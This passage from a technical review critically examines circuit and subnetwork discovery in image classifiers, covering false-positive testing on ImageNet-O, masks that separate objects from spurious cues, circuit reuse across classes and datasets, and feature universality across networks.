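### What 98% means on ImageNet-O

ImageNet-O is the only test set whose labels give some information about false positives. To make it, Hendrycks and colleagues took pictures from a larger version of ImageNet, removed those in the usual 1,000 classes, and kept the remaining pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. For example, the network classified a photosphere, the visible surface of a star, as a jellyfish with 99% confidence. The dataset tests whether a classifier can detect pictures unlike anything it was trained on. Ideally, the classifier has low confidence in every class for these pictures.

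The copy of ImageNet-O on Hugging Face nevertheless gives every image one of 200 ordinary ImageNet labels. These are presumably the classes that the ResNet-50 wrongly predicted, which would explain how the full ResNet-101 could match 81% of them. If so, the 98% that Anani and colleagues cite as their highest accuracy is closer to a false-positive rate, because it means that the jellyfish circuit outputs "jellyfish" for nearly all the pictures that a similar network had misclassified as jellyfish.

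Some of these answers are right, because some of the pictures contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected a random sample of 400 ImageNet-O images and found an object from the 1,000 classes in 20.2% of those they could judge. If the same share held for the images in this experiment, at least 78% of the pictures would be false positives for the circuit, even if every such object matched the label.

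These images are unusually deceptive, so the same rate shouldn't be expected on ordinary pictures of spaniels. A faithful circuit should also repeat the network's mistakes. But the full network makes this mistake on 81% of the images and the certified circuits output the labelled class on 98%, so on at least 17% the circuit outputs that class and the full network doesn't. Pruning has made the circuits more likely to identify pictures of something else as their own class.

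It is also unclear which classes this test covered. Anani and colleagues state that they used the same 100 classes for every set except OOD-CV. But ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O each cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so only about 20 of 100 randomly chosen classes would appear in each. Hugging Face's class list for ImageNet-O includes goldfish, jellyfish and jigsaw puzzle, but not African crocodile. The averages may come from fewer classes than the paper suggests, or the choice of classes may not have been fully random.

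### The false-positive test

The evaluation lacks a measure of how often each circuit assigns images from other classes to its own class. This would be easy to add. With 50 images in each of the 100 classes, every circuit could be tested on the 4,950 images from the other 99 classes, and the same could be done with ImageNet-A. The test should include similar classes, such as American alligators for the African crocodile circuit, because crocodiles are easy to distinguish from unrelated objects such as teapots.

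A classifier that is right 78% of the time over 1,000 equally common classes wrongly assigns, on average, about 0.02% of other classes' images to any given class. If the certified crocodile circuit had a false positive rate close to this and still found 94% of the crocodiles in ImageNet-A, it would be a far better crocodile detector than the network it came from. If its false positive rate were 50%, its accuracy on crocodiles would be very weak evidence that it can distinguish them from other classes.

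Results between these extremes need a comparison with the full network at equal accuracy on crocodiles. With a large enough constant added to its crocodile score, the full network will also find 94% of the crocodiles in ImageNet-A, but it will mislabel many other pictures as crocodiles. If the certified circuit mislabels fewer pictures at the same accuracy, pruning has isolated something useful about crocodiles. Otherwise, adding a constant works at least as well as removing 2,500 channels.

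## Masks that separate the object from a misleading cue

Separating the channels for hummingbirds from those for feeders requires photographs that show one without the other. The feeder is a spurious cue, something that predicts the label in the training images but is not part of what the label means.

Coloured digits are the usual test case because researchers can set the colours. Suppose 95% of the training images show each digit in its own colour, with 2s in green and 4s in yellow. A network can classify those 95% correctly using colour alone, but it may then classify a green 4 as a 2. The question is whether such a network still contains a subnetwork that uses shape.

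Researchers use two methods to look for a subnetwork that classifies by shape, and the results support different claims. If they freeze the weights and a mask alone makes the network classify by shape, that is evidence that the trained network already contained such a subnetwork. If they retrain the remaining weights after masking, good results show only that the structure is useful, because the network may have learnt to use shape during retraining.

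### A mask for digits and a mask for colours

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, assigned each of the ten MNIST digits its own colour. In one training set, every image has its digit's colour. In the other, 90% of the images do and the rest have random colours. All the test images have random colours, so a network that used only colour would score about 10%. After ordinary training, the network scored 98% on the training images and 58% on the test images.

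They then froze this network and used the Gumbel-sigmoid method of Csordás and colleagues to train two masks, one for identifying the digit and one for identifying the colour. They trained the masks on one part of the randomly coloured images and tested them on the rest. On the held-out images, the digit subnetwork was much more accurate than the full network. In the first layer, the colour mask covered more weights than the digit mask. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a heavily biased network contains an unbiased subnetwork.

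No weight changed, so this is evidence of the first kind. However, the mask was trained on correctly labelled digits in random colours, which the original training lacked, and it could have learnt the shapes from them.

### Modular risk minimisation

For their practical method, Zhang and colleagues gave up the randomly coloured images. Modular risk minimisation uses only the biased training data:

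1. Save the network's random starting weights, then train it in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the trained weights and train a mask on the same biased images, with a penalty that favours small masks.
3. Keep the weights whose logits are above zero and fix the others at zero.
4. Return the kept weights to their saved starting values and train them again on the biased images.

Step 4 discards everything the network learnt in step 1 except the mask's record of which weights to keep. The table gives accuracy on test images with a random colour or background.

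| Test images | Ordinary training | Modular risk minimisation | Ordinary training on unbiased images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 57.8% | 73.0% | 99.0% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 43.7% | 54.9% | 72.4% |
| Objects on scenery | 37.3% | 39.4% | 56.5% |

All the figures for modular risk minimisation come from after step 4, so they measure how useful the structure is. They don't show that the network from step 1 could recognise shapes with the mask applied.

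Zhang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gain on digits. Random masks that kept the same share of weights stayed below 60%, so a smaller network isn't enough. Assigning the colours to different digits before step 4 lowered accuracy only slightly, so the structure isn't tied to particular pairs such as green and 2. But the advantage disappeared when they gave the kept weights new random starting values, so the mask is useful only with its original starting weights. One possible reason is that step 4 begins from a network already partly sensitive to shape, since Zhou and colleagues found that a mask on random weights can classify digits.

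Reversed colours are a harder test than random ones because they point to the wrong answer. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, reversed the link between colour and label at test time. Learning a mask together with the weights raised a convolutional network's accuracy only from 35.2% to 38.2%. Changing the training objective to favour features that predict equally well in several training sets raised it to 67.7% without a mask and 71.9% with one.

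### Why a small mask might prefer the shape

Modular risk minimisation relies on the penalty to favour shape over colour. Suppose one feature gives the shape and is always right, while 25 separate cues are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote of the 25 cues is right on 99.96% of the training images, so its accuracy is almost the same as the shape's. The penalty favours the shape because using it takes one weight, while the vote takes 25. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers.

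Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, use almost the same linear example to argue that the mask will tend to keep the cues. Let $\pi_0$ be the probability that the mask keeps the shape weight, $\pi_i$ the probability that it keeps the weight of cue $i$, and $p$ the share of images on which each cue is right. Let $\alpha_i$ be the trained weight of cue $i$ divided by that of the shape. They prove that the error of the masked classifier is at most

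$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2\left(\pi_0 + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i\right)^2}{4\sum_i \alpha_i^2 + 1}\right)$$

On test images with random cues, $p$ is one half and the cue term vanishes. On biased training images $p$ is higher, so keeping the cue weights lowers the bound. The remedy is to add conflicting images, on which the cue points to the wrong class, until each cue is right only half the time. For cues that are right 90% of the time, conflicting images would have to replace 44% of the data.

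This argument concerns an upper limit on the error, and that limit can fall while the error stays the same. It also leaves out the penalty on size that the opposing argument depends on. The experiments by Park and colleagues are more persuasive. On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, ordinary training scored 62.4% and modular risk minimisation scored 61.0%. With 5% conflicting images, both scored 95.2%. The gain that Zhang and colleagues found evidently depends on details of the data or the network.

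*Agree to Disagree* (2022) tried modular risk minimisation on images where the cue predicts the label perfectly throughout training. The resulting subnetworks did no better than chance when the cue was randomised. The paper concludes that the original network had ignored the object completely and contained no unbiased subnetwork. This may be true, but the failed search doesn't show it. When the cue is perfect, no training image can distinguish a mask that relies on the object from one that relies on the cue, so the search could miss an existing object subnetwork. Training a mask on images with random cues would have been a better test.

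Park and colleagues propose finding the conflicting images automatically, by training a deliberately biased network and picking out the images it misclassifies. They give those images extra weight while training a mask on the frozen main network, then fine-tune the remaining weights. With 0.5% conflicting images, the method scored 93.4% on the coloured digits.

Much of that success comes from the extra weight on conflicting images. In a separate experiment with 1% conflicting images and a weaker optimiser, ordinary training scored 43.1%. Fine-tuning the whole network with the extra weight raised this to 73.2%, and masking the network first raised it to 84.8%. The extra weight added about 30 points and the mask about 12. The mask's gain is again evidence that the structure is useful, since it remains after fine-tuning.

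### Results before and after fine-tuning

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so its experiments bear on both claims. The method trains a mask with one switch for each filter of a frozen network, using biased images labelled for both the cue and the class. It weights the images so that the cue no longer predicts the class. With ten classes and a cue that fits 99% of the images, each conflicting image gets a weight of 90 and each of the others about 0.1. The method also trains a small classifier to read the cue from the network's last features, and penalises the mask for any cue information the classifier recovers.

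The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images, averaged over three runs. The misleading cue is the background colour for the digits and a type of image damage, such as blur or noise, for CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Cue fits | Original network | Masked, weights frozen | Masked, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Digits | 99.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
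| Digits | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |

On the digits, most of the improvement comes before fine-tuning changes any weights. In the last two rows, the frozen mask doesn't help at all and fine-tuning adds 12 to 19 points, so the improvement in the last column isn't evidence that the method found a less biased subnetwork in those cases.

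Removing filters at random or by weight size never improved on the original digit network, so the gain depends on which filters are removed. As with Park and colleagues, most of the gain comes from the extra weight on conflicting images. When the cue matched 99% of the digits, accuracy was 96.0% without the penalty on cue information but 91.1% without the extra weight. Without either, it was 91.9%, still three points above the original network. That small gain is the best evidence here that a mask trained on biased data, without the penalty or the extra weight, can find shape detectors in a frozen network, although the team still used unbiased validation images to choose the best mask.

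Two misleading cues at once were much harder to separate from the object. On digits with two background colours, a fully connected network's accuracy on images where both colours were misleading rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%.

### A subnetwork without labels for the cue

Labels for the cue are often unavailable because nobody knew about the cue when they collected the data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, infer the cue from how a trained network groups its images. In one example, a network classifies celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset as blond or not blond. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so gender is a strong cue. When they grouped the network's last features into eight clusters, the clusters matched gender slightly better than hair colour.

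Their method, PruSC, has four steps:

1. Group the training images into eight clusters by the network's last features before the output.
2. Select about a tenth of the images, with the same number from each class. Start with images in clusters where at least 90% of the members belong to another class, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. Draw the rest evenly from the remaining clusters.
3. Freeze the weights and train a mask on the selected images, with the loss of Csordás and colleagues plus a contrastive term.
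4. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the same images for a few epochs.

The contrastive term for an image with features $z$ is

$$-\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_i^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{p}\exp(z\cdot z_p^{+}/\tau)+\sum_{n}\exp(z\cdot z_n^{-}/\tau)}$$

where the $z^{+}$ are features of images with the same class from other clusters, the $z^{-}$ are features of images from the same cluster, and $\tau$ is a constant. Minimising it draws the blond man's features towards those of blond women and away from those of the dark-haired men around him.

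Le and colleagues measure success by worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the combination of class and cue that it classifies least accurately. They used three sets of images. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and its training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. In ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs, nearly half of the benign images but none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, so the team pasted patches into malignant photographs for the test.

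| Images | Original network | PruSC |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 49.7% | 89.7% |
| ISIC | 34.4% | 75.1% |

PruSC did better than Park and colleagues' method on all three. On Waterbirds, that method scored 66.4%, below the original network. Countering one cue can still hurt a group defined by another. When Le and colleagues divided the CelebA portraits by age instead of gender, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

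They conclude that the trained network contains a subnetwork that uses only features relevant to the class. Their own ablation on CelebA, with a ResNet-18, doesn't support this:

| Version | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | about 50% |
| Masked, weights frozen | 43.7% |
| No mask, whole network fine-tuned | 78.9% |
| No mask, only the last layer retrained | 79.5% |
| Masked, then fine-tuned (PruSC) | 89.6% |

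With its weights frozen, the masked network performed worse than the original. But fine-tuning with the mask beat fine-tuning without it by about 11 points.

Such a network may still contain a less biased subnetwork that this search didn't find. De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried a version of their method without cue labels, which uses the predictions of a network trained for one epoch as guesses about the cue. With frozen weights, this raised accuracy on unbiased CelebA images from 76.5% to 87.5%, although they report only the three best runs. Alternatively, PruSC's mask may keep the right features but leave the output layer with the wrong weights for them. Retraining only the last layer of the masked network would test this.

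Retraining only the last layer, with no mask, reached 79.5% in the table, so the frozen earlier layers already carried a good deal of information about hair colour that the original output layer used badly. On Waterbirds, an existing method that retrains the last layer on data balanced with cue labels reached 91.5%, nine points more than PruSC. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits single weights of a trained classifier and reports the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds among the methods it compares. An edit that small has little room to store a bird detector, so the network probably had one already.

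Only accuracy on new images can show that a subnetwork recognises waterbirds in general, because a network can classify the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly by memorising them. A mask trained with extra weight on those images might keep the channels that store them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) looks for such channels by pruning a ResNet-50 and measuring each group's accuracy on the training set.

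### Whether the mask learnt the answer from balanced images

The large gains from frozen masks all depended on images that the researchers had chosen or weighted so that the cue didn't predict the class. A mask can learn from such images even when the network has learnt nothing, so the digit mask of Zhang and colleagues might have built a shape detector that the trained network lacked. The objection that the mask did the learning is weaker for De Moura Matos and colleagues, because their mask has one switch per filter and can store much less information than a mask with one per weight. Their comparisons with random and size-based pruning don't answer the objection, since they test the choice of filters and not the role of the trained weights.

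For photographs, the shape detectors may also predate the biased training. Le and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, and De Moura Matos and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10 and CelebA. A subnetwork that recognises birds could be left over from that earlier training. This doesn't matter for repairing the classifier, but it does matter for the claim that a network learns the object even when a cue would be enough.

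To answer the objection, a researcher could train the same kind of mask, with the same balanced images and settings, on three networks:

- the network trained on the biased digits
- a network with random weights
- a network trained only to name colours, on images where the shape says nothing about the colour

The colour network is the more demanding control because it has useful features, but its training never required it to distinguish a 4 from a 2. If the masked biased network classifies digits much better than the masked colour network, the difference must come from something the biased network learnt about shape. If both perform equally well, the balanced images and general-purpose features are enough to explain the result.

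## Whether circuits carry over between classes, tasks and networks

Some filters in image classifiers respond to seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these filters polysemantic and describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such filters allow a small test of whether circuits carry over, because researchers can change the images while keeping the target filter the same.

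Hamblin and colleagues set out two possibilities. The images might share a feature that people overlook, in which case a single circuit would produce the filter's response to all of them. Or the filter might combine separate detectors, so that each kind of image would have its own subcircuit, a smaller circuit that preserves the filter's response to those images alone.

### Terriers and metal cylinders

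Hamblin and colleagues looked for polysemantic filters in the AlexNet they had trained with a sparsity penalty. For each filter, they collected the 300 image patches that activated it most, taking only one from any photograph. They recorded how all the filters in the same layer responded to each patch, and searched for filters whose patches fell into distinct groups. One was conv5:9, in the last convolutional layer. The patches that activate it most show either terriers' faces or metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

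They scored the upstream kernels with ActGrad, separately on the terrier patches and the cylinder patches. They used each set of scores to extract subcircuits of 70 sizes, from 50% of the relevant kernels down to 0.5%.

As the terrier and cylinder subcircuits shrank, each lost the response to the other's images first, so over a range of sizes each worked only for its own images. Both preserved the response to their own images down to small sizes. Hamblin and colleagues compared the kernels of the two at the smallest size that kept the average change on their own images below 15% of the original mean activation. The subcircuits used the same kernels in the first layer, which detects edges and other simple patterns, and diverged in later layers.

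As a control, they randomly divided the patches into two halves, each containing both terriers and cylinders. The resulting subcircuits worked equally well on each other's images and overlapped heavily in every layer. The separation in the main experiment therefore comes from the difference between terriers and cylinders, not from the small number of patches. The same analysis also separated another filter, conv5:161, which responds to monkey faces and written text, into two subcircuits.

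These filters are probably favourable examples, because the search selected filters whose images already formed distinct groups in the layer's representation. The tests also cover only sufficiency. To test necessity, a researcher could delete the kernels that belong only to the terrier subcircuit and check whether the filter still responds to cylinders but no longer to terriers.

### Arcs and corners

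A filter with one obvious meaning can also have separable subcircuits. AlexNet's conv4:53 responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues showed it quarter-circle arcs with different radii and orientations, and it responded to most kinds. They then picked an arc that produced a strong response and used pruning to extract a subcircuit for that image alone.

The subcircuit still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but no longer to arcs at other angles. A second subcircuit, pruned for an arc at a different angle, behaved the same way, and the two had an IoU below 0.1. This circle detector therefore seems to combine separate arc detectors, each covering one orientation and many sizes.

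An IoU of 0.1 is also what two random selections would have if each kept 18% of the kernels. The subcircuits share few kernels, but without their sizes we can't tell whether they overlap less than expected by chance. In conv5:9, by contrast, the circuits for terriers and cylinders used the same first-layer kernels. The difference is probably because a photograph contains edges in every direction, while an arc contains edges in only a few.

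The team also tested right-angled corners, which pushed the filter's activation below zero. Subcircuits pruned for a corner preserved this inhibition for corners of every size, and for the same corner after a quarter turn. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that convolution explains the result for rotated corners. After a quarter turn, a corner still has one horizontal and one vertical line, but in new positions, and a kernel that detects a line will detect it in any position. So a circuit can carry over to a new image because of the network's architecture, even if the network never learned to treat the two images alike.

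Photographs are harder to analyse this way because each contains many things. Kwon and colleagues extracted 20 concept circuits in ResNet50 using a single image. A subcircuit pruned to preserve the class score for that photograph could mix parts of several of these circuits, and only some of those parts would be useful for another photograph of the same class.

### Tabbies with pyjamas and joysticks

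Rajaram and colleagues built the CatFish dataset to test whether a network reuses one concept in several classes. They combined ten ImageNet classes with very different meanings, which served as the concepts, into 20 pairs, such as tabby and pyjamas or sports car and loafer. Each image contains one picture of each concept in the pair, shrunk to 100 by 100 pixels and placed on a plain background without overlapping. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 3,000 images per pair to classify images by pair rather than by individual concept.

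To find the tabby circuit, they ran Cross-Layer Attribution on 25 images that each contained two tabbies. They searched the last three layers of the network and then cut the circuit while the network classified ordinary CatFish images:

1. Run the image through the intact network and save the activations in the circuit's first two layers.
2. Set the circuit's channels in the first of these layers to zero, and compute the next layer.
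3. In that next layer, restore every channel outside the circuit to its saved value.
4. Run the rest of the network as usual.

This cuts only the connections between the circuit's own channels in two neighbouring layers.

Cutting the circuits greatly reduced accuracy on classes that contained the concept. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, because the network stopped assigning their images to classes that contained the concept. Cutting the most active channels had the same two effects, but the drop was much smaller. Cutting channels chosen at random or by weight size made almost no difference.

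The network's mistakes are more informative than its accuracy. With ten concepts in 20 pairs, each concept appears in four classes on average, so a network that has completely lost one concept should still be right about a quarter of the time on pictures that contain it. After the team cut the sports car circuit, the network was about equally likely to assign a picture of a sports car and a loafer to any of the classes that include a loafer, so it still recognised the loafer but not the sports car. The probability of the correct class fell gradually as the researchers cut larger tabby circuits.

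They also searched for circuits in the opposite direction, starting from images of a whole class such as tabby with pyjamas. The circuit for the pair overlapped heavily with the tabby and pyjama circuits combined. The circuits for tabby with pyjamas and tabby with joystick shared five channels across the three layers, and the images that activated those channels most showed tabbies.

CatFish gives good evidence that one circuit can serve several classes, but its design makes reuse unusually easy. The two pictures never overlap, so each mostly activates its own channels. InceptionV1 had also learnt tabbies and pyjamas as separate ImageNet classes before the fine-tuning, so it already had detectors to combine. Reuse among natural classes, such as a wheel circuit that serves both cars and trucks, would be harder to isolate because the wheel always appears with the vehicle.

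The random baseline is also weaker than it looks. Step 3 restores every channel outside the selection, so selecting a few random channels leaves nearly all the signal intact. Comparing against the most active channels is a stricter test, since those channels respond to the concept.

The same researchers tried the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Text in a picture can mislead CLIP, which may identify an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod. The researchers found a circuit for text, then tested CLIP on naming the colour of traffic lights with the wrong colour written over them. Removing the circuit, which made up only 6% of the connections in one layer, raised accuracy from 3% to 87%. They tried three layers and several circuit sizes, so the 87% may partly reflect a favourable choice of settings. Even so, it is a useful example of a circuit for one concept affecting a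 task predictably.

### Connections shared between categories

Unlike CatFish's 20 classes, whose ingredients are known, ImageNet's 1,000 classes have no list of common ingredients. Andrade and Konkle measured the overlap between every pair of their AlexNet category circuits and found that most pairs overlapped heavily, though some were quite separate. Part of this overlap is due to the size of the circuits. Each kept roughly half of the network's connections (45% or 55%, depending on what they mean by "sparsity"), and two random selections of that size would have an IoU between 0.29 and 0.38.

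The 2026 circuits from Andrade and colleagues are much smaller and share progressively fewer connections in later layers. By layer 6, the first fully connected layer, the median connection belongs to only 3 of the 1,000 circuits. When the team pooled the circuits into two groups, living things and objects, the groups grew more separate through the early convolutional layers. In the later fully connected layers, many connections belonged almost exclusively to one group.

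Some of this decline follows from the sizes of the circuits. The circuits keep about 93% of the weights in layer 1, and any two circuits of that size must share at least 86% of the layer's weights, whatever they compute. The heavy overlap there results from the method removing so few weights, so it isn't evidence that the categories need the same edge detectors.

In layer 6, each category's circuit keeps 5.2% of the connections, so the average connection belongs to 52 of the 1,000 circuits. If the connections were chosen at random, nearly every connection would belong to between 30 and 75 circuits. Instead, half belong to 3 or fewer, so the other half must belong to about 100 on average.

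The division between living things and objects suggests that related categories account for some of the heavily used connections. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, for example, and their circuits might well run through the same channels. But a few large weights that matter for almost any category would produce the same average. Overlap also shows only that circuits share parts, not that those parts do the same thing in each circuit. Neither study reports running one category's circuit on images of another, such as a beagle circuit on foxhounds, which would show directly how much of the circuit carries over.

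Vision transformers show a similar pattern. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for class circuits made of connections between the model's components. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. The revolver circuit most resembled the circuits for rifles.

They also repeated the search for the same class with different samples of its images, and the resulting circuits had an IoU of only 0.6 to 0.8. Any comparison between classes needs this kind of repeat as a baseline. An IoU of 0.6 between two breeds would indicate a real difference if repeated searches for "corgi" agreed at 0.97, but if they agreed at 0.7, it would be close to the highest value to expect. Żukowska and colleagues believe that the imperfect agreement reflects redundancy, with several overlapping circuits able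 to do the same job. It could also come from connections whose effect was close to the removal threshold, which would be kept with some samples of images and removed with others.

One experiment tests whether a circuit carries over to a different task. Researchers found circuits for three kinds of gun in a version of CLIP, then weakened the corresponding signals while the model matched images with captions. The test data contained inserted words related to danger, meant to make the model retrieve the wrong items. Weakening the signals for any one of the three circuits reduced the rate of these errors from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7% and hardly changed ordinary retrieval. Because the three effects are so similar, the useful part may be something all three circuits share.

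### Masks reused on other datasets

Circuits are hard to move to a new dataset because it usually has different classes, so the old output layer no longer fits. Most of the evidence therefore comes from engineers who reuse a mask and retrain the weights. As with the masks for coloured digits, good accuracy after retraining is not evidence that the frozen network contained a circuit for the new task.

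Paganini and Forde (2020), in *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, compared masks from 28 combinations of four architectures and seven datasets. The architectures ranged from LeNet, a small digit classifier, to ResNet18, and the datasets included handwritten characters, house numbers and CIFAR-10. They were looking for lottery tickets, sparse subnetworks that train well from the network's original starting weights. To find one, they trained the network, pruned 20% of what remained, reset the surviving weights to their starting values, and repeated.

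Paganini and Forde tried seven pruning techniques and found that the masks depended heavily on which one they used. The techniques differed in whether they removed single weights or whole units, and in whether they ranked weights within each layer or across the entire network. With the same starting weights and data, different techniques produced subnetworks with similar accuracy but little or no overlap. Resetting the surviving weights instead of continuing from their trained values also changed the mask significantly. A network therefore has many good subnetworks, and two masks are comparable only if the same procedure produced them.

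With the procedure fixed, masks from different datasets were still largely dissimilar, even for closely related datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In LeNet, with about 99% of the weights removed, masks from different datasets shared 6% to 10% of their remaining weights, compared with about 1% expected for two random masks of that size.

Paganini and Forde conclude that the masks contain a core that all the datasets use. The overlap is well above chance, but the shared starting weights could explain some of it. All the networks of one architecture began with identical weights, and pruning by size tends to keep weights that started large, whatever the dataset. In AlexNet, the starting values of the weights in the single-dataset tickets were more widely spread than those of the network as a whole.

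They then built a combined mask from the weights that survived on all five of the datasets with ten classes. Each LeNet had kept 64% of its weights after only two rounds of pruning. About 15% of the weights survived on all five datasets, only slightly more than the 11% expected if the masks had been independent. Ranking weights across the whole network could account for part of this difference, because a layer that loses few weights on every dataset will contribute many to the combined mask. After retraining, the combined mask performed about as well as masks of similar size from a single dataset. Whether or not it captures a common mechanism, combining masks is a quicker way to find a subnetwork because the five searches can run in parallel, although it doesn't reduce the total computation.

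In *Visual Prompting Upgrades Neural Network Sparsification*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) froze the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They then used ImageNet to train a mask together with a visual prompt, an adjustable border added to every image. Finally, they fine-tuned the weights the mask kept on other datasets. The table shows how many percentage points their masks gained over two alternatives transferred in the same way.

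| Fine-tuned on | Weights removed | Gain over pruning by weight size | Gain over a trained mask without the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80% | 3.97 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 2.75 | 0.80 |

With 60% of the weights removed, the subnetwork did better on Tiny-ImageNet than the full network after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues conclude that their masks transfer well, but Tiny-ImageNet is an easy test of transfer because its pictures are small versions of ImageNet photographs.

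The border may also account for much of the improvement. When Jin and colleagues switched it off at different stages of a related experiment on CIFAR-100, they found that it helped more during fine-tuning than during the search for the mask. The fairest measure of the masks themselves is probably the difference between the two alternatives in the table, neither of which uses a border. Training the mask scored 2.4 points higher than pruning by size on Tiny-ImageNet and about 2 points higher on CIFAR-100. This modest advantage doesn't show whether the weights kept by the trained mask serve the same function on both datasets.

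### The same circuit in a different network

The reused masks all came from networks with the same starting weights, or from a single trained network. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make the much bolder claim that analogous features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks, which they call universality. Researchers could then compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for every new network. If the claim is mostly false, they would have to choose a few important networks to study and start again whenever those changed.

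Olah and colleagues describe the claim that circuits carry over between networks as speculative and their own evidence for it as anecdotal. They had found the same couple of simple features in several architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and residual networks, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. One was the curve detector, which responds to a curved line at a particular angle.

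They also say that better evidence would require identifying matching features in several layers of several networks, then showing that the weights between those features have the same structure. Finding two channels that are active on the same images isn't enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together despite being different features.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) comes closest to this standard. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. InceptionV1 has 15 of them in one early layer, each for a different orientation. The weights suggest that each detector combines a group of channels that respond to fine detail anywhere with a group that respond to smoothness anywhere, rather than building on earlier detectors that already had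 an orientation. The spatial arrangement of the two groups sets the orientation.

The team checked for the groups using matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few patterns. Each pattern has a list of channels and a map of where they excite or inhibit the detector. The two main patterns in InceptionV1 corresponded to fine detail and smoothness, and the team found the same two in AlexNet, in a version of InceptionV3 and in a residual network. Similar detectors also appeared at about the same depth in different architectures, 29% to 33% of the way through the network.

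The result is convincing for this feature. InceptionV1 has a narrow layer just before the detectors, which might have produced two clear groups artificially, but the groups also appeared in networks without such a layer. However, the circuit spans only two neighbouring layers near the image, where networks are most likely to be similar. The team also identified the circuit from the weights and did not prune the networks to test whether those connections were sufficient.

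No study seems to have extracted pruned circuits for the same behaviour from separately trained convolutional classifiers and tested whether they match. One obstacle is that IoU is meaningless between such networks, because channel numbering is arbitrary and channel 12 in one network has no particular relation to channel 12 in another. A researcher would first have to pair the channels, for example by how strongly their activations correlate over the same images, and then compare the corresponding kernels.

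Pairing each channel with its best available match in the other network would make any two circuits look somewhat alike. A study that compares circuits this way would therefore need to pair random sets of channels of the same size as a baseline. It would also need to repeat the search within each network to measure how much agreement is possible. When Lepori and colleagues trained the same mask three times on one ResNet50, the circuits for number overlapped by as little as 0.13, so a poor match between two networks could just mean that the search is unreliable.

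Networks might also tend to reach analogous solutions to a task, while the particular features and circuits can vary with the architecture, the training settings and the random starting weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls this weak universality. If it holds, it would help researchers know what to look for in a new network, but they would still have to find each circuit again.

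*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) gives some statistical support for similarities between networks beyond a single feature. It separates the weights of convolutional networks into spatial patterns within kernels and combinations of channels, then compares networks trained on different sets of images. The spatial patterns were the same across datasets, and the channel combinations also showed signs of agreement. The same spatial patterns also appeared in networks trained on random labels, but VGG-type networks trained this way encoded images differently. Networks can therefore share kernel patterns but use them differently, so finding familiar kernels in a new classifier is weak evidence that it contains a familiar circuit.
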